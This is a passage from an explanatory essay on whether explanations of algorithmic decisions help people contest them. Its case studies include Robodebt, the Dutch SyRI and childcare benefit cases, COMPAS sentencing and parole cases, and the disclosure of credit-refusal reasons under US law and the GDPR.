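The first letters told people about a mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income, but did not clearly explain the averaging. People who did not respond, or could not prove what they had earned each fortnight, could end up with a debt based on the average. Since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, they might need payslips from casual jobs they had left years before. This reversed the burden of proof, because the government had no evidence of what they had earned in the relevant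 fortnights.

A plain statement of the rule would have exposed the error at once: "We divided your yearly income by 26 and assumed you earned that much every fortnight." A student who had worked only over the summer would have known this was false, and a lawyer would have known to ask whether the law allowed it. Nobody needed to study the inside of a model, because the calculation was a simple division.

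Yet exposing the rule did not stop the scheme. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes in its overview *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) that the scheme was already drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking that "they can't possibly have done that," according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Tribunal members ruled against it in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government could accept a loss in one of these cases without changing what it did to everyone else. First-level tribunal rulings set no binding precedent, and the tribunal did not publish them.

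Lawyers in the social services department had also warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not permit debts based on averaged income. A private law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department never had the firm's draft advice finalized. These lawyers understood the rule, so a better explanation of it would have added nothing. The scheme lacked anyone outside the department who could see the advice and make the government act on it.

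The Federal Court finally ruled on averaging in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. With the government's agreement, the court declared the debt invalid because averaged annual income could not show that she owed the money. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income.

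The Robodebt Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

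SBS reported that Holmes advised raising welfare payments instead of creating a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up. A class action settlement approved in 2021 had already included A$112 million in compensation for victims, on top of refunds and canceled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the inquiry.

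### Where secrecy mattered in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a better example of harm from an opaque model, though the model was only part of the problem. An algorithm played a leading role in falsely accusing tens of thousands of families of fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare allowance, and officials checked those with high scores without seeing the reasons for the scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority held that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

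An official who knew about that input might have questioned the selection, and a parent who knew would have had strong grounds to contest it. A published list of inputs would have been enough to show that the model used nationality. If the model had instead inferred nationality from other data, someone would have had to compare its results across groups to detect this.

The scores affected whom officials investigated, but the financial ruin mostly came from the tax administration demanding a full year's allowance back from parents who had made a small mistake or could not prove that they had paid their entire share of the costs. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. For years, the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law, until it changed course in 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. A parliamentary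 inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, lawmakers and judges had all failed these families, and the government resigned the next month. It promised victims at least €30,000 each.

An explanation of the risk score would not have spared a mother from repaying everything over one missing receipt. She needed a proportionate rule and a court willing to apply it. A readable file would also have helped by showing her which document the administration thought was missing.

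Secrecy was the central issue in a separate Dutch case about the System Risk Indication, or SyRI. It combined data from agencies such as the tax administration, municipalities and benefit offices to find people worth investigating for fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) outlines the method. Each risk indicator carried points, rarer indicators carried more, and a total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. An indicator might be an undeclared bank account, or several lock-up garages together with a sudden run of vehicle registrations. Analysts then removed false positives and sent the remaining names to the agencies as risk reports.

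The state called this a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose the indicators, the model or how it had validated them, arguing that people would adjust their behavior. It also gave the judges too little information to check that description. The judges assumed, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. If the state was right, SyRI was simple enough to explain in full, and it was opaque because officials chose to keep it secret.

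The law also did not require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report, which could stay on file for two years. People therefore had little chance of challenging a report before an investigation began. The claimants were mostly civil society groups, joined by two writers and a trade union, and the judgment did not depend on proof that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. The state had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and they could not determine whether the state had dealt with that risk.

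The judges held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable." The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" of other safeguards to make up for that, so the state had an alternative to publishing it. This seems sensible, because publishing every indicator might help fraudsters evade detection, whereas an independent auditor could test the model without that risk.

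### Amsterdam's explainable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate further. The city documented the data, tested for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticized the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, states that caseworkers still made the final decisions and received training to guard against over-reliance. The city immediately gave journalists the code and documentation they asked for.

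Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each input and adds the contributions together. A caseworker can see how much each input raised or lowered the score. The model had 15 inputs, such as housing, income and previous benefits, and did not use nationality. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

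For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reporters sent their own tests to city officials, who ran them on the confidential data and returned group totals. The original model produced these results:

| Type of error | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
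| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and on Dutch applicants by the third. A model generally cannot equalize all three measures when two groups differ in how often their applications actually need investigating. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, weighting past cases differently by nationality. In tests, the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

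In mid-2023 the city tried the new model on live applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. Lighthouse attributes some of this to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold could have reduced investigations, but it might not have fixed the new bias.

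The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and dropped the whole project in the fall of 2024 amid growing political pressure. The explanations may have been accurate, but they could only show a caseworker things like whether an applicant's housing had raised her score. They couldn't show whether people like her were being flagged unfairly often, or whether the past caseworker decisions used to train the model had been right. The city found the problems by having investigators check the flagged applications and counting the mistakes for each group. Rotterdam, which had used its own welfare fraud model, told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

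## Did secret risk scores harm criminal defendants?

The Dutch state chose to keep the SyRI model secret, but in American criminal cases, companies have often kept the models secret. Courts, prisons and parole boards use recidivism scores, which rank people by how likely they are to commit another crime. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), whose developer, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

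Staff fill in the COMPAS questionnaire from a person's criminal file and an interview. The software compares the answers with data on other offenders and scores the person from 1 to 10 on pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. A separate part of the report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The scores describe groups, so they can produce odd results for individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offense.

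Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Judges came to see the scores because officials attached them to presentence reports. New York's parole board must consider the scores when deciding whether to release someone.

### Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the judge could still consider the dismissed shooting charges. Loomis's COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

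Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence resting on accurate information and could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. He also objected that the scores described groups and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows what he was able to check:

| Item | What Loomis could learn |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as 12 earlier arrests |
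| Outputs | All three scores |
| Weights | Nothing |
| Comparison group | Only that it was a national sample |
| Use of sex | Disputed, because neither side knew the method |
| Accuracy in Wisconsin | Nothing, because nobody had finished a study |

The justices upheld the sentence unanimously. They reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report as Loomis. But neither Loomis nor the judge could explain the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available." The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over her dissent.

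The majority did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must now carry five warnings:

- the company has kept the weights and the scoring method secret;
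- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that they rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
- nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

Warnings may not be enough. Loomis's report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether an offender went to prison, but the judge still mentioned them when ruling out probation.

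### Would the formula have helped him?

At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the scores. Loomis still described COMPAS as "a basis for incarcerating Mr. Loomis" in his petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, as quoted in *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024).

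Disclosing the risk score's weights probably would not have shortened Loomis's sentence. The judge had substantial grounds besides the score. Loomis had gone back to custody at least five times while on parole, and the judge did not believe his account of the shooting. The judge's own statement about what influenced him is not ideal evidence, because he was defending his sentence.

Disclosing the weights might have corrected the judge's reasoning, though. He said the scores "reinforced" what he had already concluded from Loomis's record and offenses. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, so they may have added little to that record. Someone who knew the weights could have told the judge how much he was counting the same arrests twice.

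*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor equivant, presented the ruling as permission to keep using COMPAS to aid judges. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, leaving the question to other courts. Some have avoided it on procedural grounds. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court refused to consider a due process challenge to risk assessments because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. That rule is hard to meet for a defendant who has just received an unexplained score.

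### Missing answers and a disputed answer

John Keith Walls could not see even the inputs to his risk score. He pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat in Kansas, which normally meant probation. State law allowed the judge to assign him to community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision only if he scored at least moderate risk on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), another commercial questionnaire. He scored high. His lawyer pointed out that he had no violent record and no alcohol or drug problem, and asked to see the assessment. Walls received only a cover page with totals under general headings.

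In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the trial judge had withheld the questions in Walls's risk assessment, his answers and the points for each. The judge reasoned that the disclosure law covered "diagnostic" reports, which he took to mean medical ones. The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence, holding that Walls had both a statutory and a constitutional right to the withheld material. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, and it does not establish that any answer was wrong.

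Walls had not asked for proprietary material, and the judges expressly excluded it from their order. So he won roughly what Loomis already had, plus the points for each item. This was a sensible place to start, because if an interviewer had wrongly recorded a drinking problem, Walls needed to find that line of the form, and the company's research data would not have helped him. The score also mattered more than in Loomis's case, since the judge could not impose the stricter supervision without it.

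New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, citing his "high risk" COMPAS score. He had gone to prison as a teenager for his part in a robbery in which an employee died. Over the next 26 years, he trained service dogs, volunteered with young people and went ten years without a disciplinary infraction. He found an answer in the COMPAS assessment that he disputed, but he couldn't get it corrected. Neither he nor the board knew how the software had calculated the score, Washington Monthly reported.

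Rodríguez objected that an evaluator had answered yes to the question of whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues." Rebecca Wexler, the legal scholar who wrote the Washington Monthly article, recounts that Rodríguez compared forms with other prisoners and learned of a man whose score had dropped from 8 to 1 after an evaluator changed the same answer to no. This could not prove how the change would affect Rodríguez's own score, because the other man's answers might have differed in other ways.

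Prison staff could have settled this by changing the one disputed answer and running the software again. That would have provided a counterfactual explanation without revealing Northpointe's weights. If the score had fallen to 1, the board would have known that its stated reason depended on that answer. Rodríguez won release in 2017. Of these cases, his offers the strongest evidence of a harm involving secrecy, because the board itself cited the score. But he also needed someone with the authority to correct the form.

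### What disclosure achieved in New York

New York prisoners who sued the parole board in 2018 learned much more about COMPAS than Loomis had. They were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes they had committed as minors. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to a real chance of release if they had matured, and that COMPAS might be counting their youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. By 26 he had a high score for violence and had been refused parole three times.

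Northpointe had earlier confirmed that age was an input but had not revealed how it affected the score. The weights were therefore essential to this claim, because a prisoner cannot tell from a correct date of birth whether his youth raised his score. In February 2021, the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models (the statistical formulas that combine the inputs) for two risk scales, along with the data on the comparison group.

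The prisoners' lawyers needed an expert to interpret Northpointe's material, and chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent critic of COMPAS. Northpointe argued that giving her access would threaten its "very existence." In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey a protective order, which allowed use of the material only in the lawsuit and required its return or destruction afterward. The ruling is evidence that courts can protect a trade secret without withholding it from the people challenging a decision. However, another prisoner with the same question cannot use whatever Rudin found.

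According to the order, only one of the eight named plaintiffs, Delima, had a high score. The board refused the other seven despite their favorable scores. This complicates the complaint about secrecy, because explaining COMPAS could not tell those seven why they were refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the complaint described a prisoner with a low risk of reoffending, a master's degree and praise from prison officials, whom the board refused partly because of one incident of misbehavior twenty years earlier. To understand that decision, he needed an explanation of the board's reasoning.

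The court denied the prisoners' request to proceed as a class in February 2023 but left them free to ask again, and the case was in mediation that May. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. In 2025, New York proposed a rule requiring the parole board to give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth in cases like these. New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) supported the proposal and asked the state to make clear that youth must count in favor of release. Such a rule could help Delima regardless of how COMPAS weighs his age.

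### Scores that nobody had validated

Jeffrey Ewert's case in Canada centered on a lack of research into whether five prison assessment tools were culturally biased. Ewert, who is Métis, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The Correctional Service of Canada used the tools to assess prisoners' psychopathy and risk of reoffending, and the results could affect their security level and chances of parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be biased, but it kept using them without checking.

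In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the correctional service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders accurate, because it had failed to check its risk scores. The court did not find that any score was wrong, and Ewert lost his constitutional claims because the evidence did not establish that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

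Two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only accurate record-keeping, so a prisoner could use this law to challenge a wrong entry, such as a misrecorded test score, but not to question whether the test worked. The majority's reading seems better suited to risk scores, because someone can add up the points correctly and still get a meaningless total. Giving Ewert every question and weight would not have told him whether a high score predicted reoffending among Indigenous men. To find out, the service had to follow a group of Indigenous men and compare their scores with whether they reoffended.

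ProPublica did a similar check on COMPAS without the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) used public records to compare scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, for the same reason Amsterdam could not equalize all its error rates. Knowing the formula's weights would not have settled which measure of fairness should count.

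### A score from two facts

Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used the Broward County data to build a simple statistical model from just two facts about a person, age and number of prior convictions. It correctly predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years in 66.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS.

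Four hundred people recruited online, most of whom presumably had no experience of criminal justice, also read short descriptions of defendants and made the same prediction. When 20 people's answers were pooled by majority vote, the result was right 67 percent of the time.

The company replied that COMPAS predicted risk from six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had mentioned, and that most of the others concerned a person's needs. It also said the results confirmed that COMPAS met the usual standard of accuracy for such tools. Meeting that standard does little to justify the tool's secrecy, since a public formula with two inputs did equally well.

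Later work weakened the comparison with people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the original result but noted that participants had been told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback. People generally did worse than the algorithms when they received no feedback and had more realistic information about defendants. These results did not undermine the finding about the two-input model.

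Rudin draws a broader conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). A post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model in every case, she argues, because then it would be the model, and a user can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She would use an inherently interpretable model from the start. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

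1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
3. The person has more than three prior offenses.

A defendant could check this rule in a minute and see that his age counted against him, and his lawyer could argue that it shouldn't. Rudin's team found such rules about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, so the usual argument for complicated models, that they predict better, has little support here.

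However, it may have been possible to make COMPAS understandable without replacing it. The models at issue in *Flores* were regressions, and the company counted only six inputs. Publishing the models would have given defendants most of what Rudin wanted. Even a simple model would need validating, as Ewert's case shows, and someone would still have to decide what to do with its predictions.

### What judges do with scores

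Judges do not always follow the scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law had made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to isolating the effect of seeing a score. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would receive the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool whose factors and weights are public. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The experiment covered only one county and one tool, but it suggests that a score can have little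 effect on decisions even when its formula is public.

Scores can also affect similar defendants differently. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a hypothetical drug case for *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment:

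| Defendant | Chance of incarceration without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Both defendants had the same risk information, so an explanation of the score could not account for the difference. A court reviewing a real sentence would have to learn how the judge had interpreted the score. Judges may not describe this reliably, but a statement made at sentencing is harder to adapt to an appeal than one made afterward, as in Loomis's case.

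Departing from a score is not necessarily an improvement either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better. A requirement to give reasons might help a reviewer tell a useful override from a poor one, whereas an account of the formula would be the same for both. (Experiments on showing explanations to decision-makers test a separate question, whether the explanations help them notice a model's errors.)

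Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. New York's parole regulations are narrower. If the board refuses release despite a favorable COMPAS score, it must identify the scale it departed from and give an individualized reason. This rule protects people like the seven *Flores* plaintiffs with favorable scores. It does not require a similar explanation when the board follows a high score, which is when someone in Rodríguez's position would need one.

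## Do the reasons given for refused credit let people correct a mistake?

Credit is a good place to see what routine explanations achieve when a decision rests on a mistake, because since the 1970s American lenders have had to give reasons when they turn someone down for a low credit score. New York's parole board, by contrast, can follow a high risk score without explaining it. Europeans have a newer right to an explanation under data protection law, but courts are still working out what it covers.

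### From a credit file to a refusal

A credit bureau collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports and scores based on them. German bureaus also use personal details such as address, age and sex, according to *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a paper by the German consumer federation vzbv.

To build a score, statisticians compare past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't. A common method, logistic regression, estimates the odds of repayment from a weighted sum of facts about the borrower:

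ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is its weight. The statisticians then convert the result into points, often so that every 20 extra points double the estimated odds. The lender picks a cut-off and may add rules, such as a minimum income.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 160 points, and an applicant gets 120. Her file includes a missed loan payment that really belongs to a namesake. (The numbers are invented.)

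| Factor | Her points | Highest possible | Short of highest | Average for people who barely passed | Short of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 90 | 40 | 66 | 16 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 65 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 60 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 30 | 5 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 245 | 125 | 164 | 44 |

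The lender now has to turn this table into a few phrases, which US rules call the "principal reasons." Under the official commentary on those rules, the lender can choose the factors on which she scored furthest below applicants who barely passed, or furthest below applicants in general. It can also use another method if the results are substantially similar.

Her biggest shortfalls are card balances and payment history when she is compared with people who barely passed. If the comparison is a perfect score instead, the biggest is the length of her credit history, and card balances come third. Both rankings use the same file and the same model. So a principal reason is a kind of contrastive explanation, but the letter doesn't have to identify the people she is compared with.

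If the letter lists card balances first and payment history second, she will probably start with her cards. Paying them off would add at most 35 points, bringing her score to 155, which is still too low for the loan. Removing the namesake's missed payment would add 40 and get her the loan. She can't learn this from the letter, because it leaves out the points, the cut-off and the entry that lowered her score the most. The commentary even allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

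### What an American applicant receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the required score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, so in principle the law requires a faithful explanation, though a very short one. Regulation B's commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

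A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her see the evidence. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau that supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. She has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and she can dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete any information that it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

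For the applicant in the example, the two laws work well together. She knows from the stated reason, "payment history", where to look in her file, and there she finds a loan she never took out. But correcting the file doesn't oblige the lender to reopen its decision. She usually has to apply again, so proving that the refusal was based on another person's debt may only improve her chances next time.

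### How often the file is wrong

The most careful evidence on errors in credit reports is fairly old. For a December 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had researchers help 1,001 people review their reports from the three national credit bureaus. The participants disputed any errors that might affect their scores.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 26% |
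| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a lower-risk band, which could mean cheaper credit | 5% |

About four in five of those who filed disputes got some change, but some changes were incomplete. In a follow-up study published in 2015, the commission contacted 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and nearly half of the 84 planned to give up.

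Other figures are harder to compare. In 2021, Consumer Reports asked almost 6,000 volunteers to check their files, and 34 percent found at least one mistake. Many of the mistakes were in names or addresses, which don't necessarily affect a score, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, reported in January 2022 that the three bureaus granted relief on fewer than 2 percent of certain complaints in 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. People often complain to the regulator after a dispute has failed, and the bureaus blamed many of the complaints on paid credit-repair firms. Still, a drop that steep suggests success depends partly on how the bureaus choose to handle complaints, not only on whether the files are wrong.

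These errors are too common to call "rare and scattered," the phrase Karlan and Kugelberg used in arguing against a right to explanation. Yet the FTC's participants, with their files and someone to help read them, corrected the errors without seeing a scoring formula. Ordinary applicants don't have that help, so the FTC's results probably overstate how many errors people would catch on their own.

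### When the model is complicated

A lender using a neural network has to estimate what each factor contributed, usually with a post-hoc method, because the model has no column of points to read off. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that a lender could not use the complexity of its own model to excuse a missing or vague reason. It also cautioned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the shops she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

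The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* names the one on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the one on sample forms, along with guidance on investigating disputed credit reports. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final," according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the CFPB did not dispute any of the documents' conclusions in its notice.

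The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. A lender breaks the law if it sends a vague letter and blames its neural network. But the regulator is no longer publicly committed to reading the law that way, which matters because few applicants will sue over the wording of a letter.

The CFPB went further in April 2026, when it rewrote parts of Regulation B. It rejected liability for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The rule took effect on July 21, but the CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB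 Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the new reading of the statute.

A refused applicant's letter can't make up for this because it covers only her own case. Two disputes show what comparing many applicants can add.

### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He wrote that customer service could only cite the algorithm as the reason. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

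The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for example if only one of them holds the loans and the other is an authorized user on the cards. The bank was able to identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, but the department criticized poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

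Telling Hansson's wife about those factors at the start would probably have prevented some of the anger. US law didn't clearly require the bank to do so, because a lender that approves a card and sets the limit itself has not necessarily refused anything. But a good explanation of her limit could not have shown that the bank treated women fairly, because the department needed the applicants' data to determine that.

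In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell. She alleged that some of its refusal letters had failed to give the reasons accurately. She also alleged that one of its models had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. Under a separate rule, she alleged, Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. No court ruled on the allegations. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and report to Campbell's office.

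Someone who has already graduated can't act on the reason "default rate at your college" by changing colleges. But as with Kenji's race in the hiring example, knowing the reason can help her contest the decision. An accurate letter could have led an applicant or her lawyer to ask whether the lender should be using that factor at all.

### Europe's right to the logic

European law distinguishes more sharply between seeing the data and learning how a model used it. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, without having to show that the company made a decision. The article also provides for "meaningful information about the logic involved," but guarantees it only for the automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant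 effects. Article 22 permits them only in limited circumstances, generally with a right to human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

Credit scoring fits this arrangement badly because a bureau calculates the score but a bank refuses the loan. The bureau could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know the formula.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case against the German regulator that oversees SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The judges held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role. The GDPR therefore allows such scoring only under certain conditions, as PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) summarizes.

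The woman's lawsuit, which she had filed in 2020, then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In December 2025 the court found SCHUFA's explanation inadequate and ordered the regulator to act. According to IHK Saarland, general information was not enough, and SCHUFA had to describe the procedure it had actually applied to her.

By then the Court of Justice of the EU had also ruled on what an adequate explanation contains, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data were used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result,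 which is a counterfactual explanation and has its own limits.

The court also ruled that national law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a rule. A company that wants to withhold a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This procedure resembles the protective order in the *Flores* parole case, except that the judge or regulator may be the only outsider who sees the material.

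### SCHUFA's narrow victory

Four people tested these principles in Germany. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter listing their stored data and the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters, in which SCHUFA used a scale of plus and minus signs to rate groups of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history. The letter did not explain why the man's estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in scores requested by the same bank.

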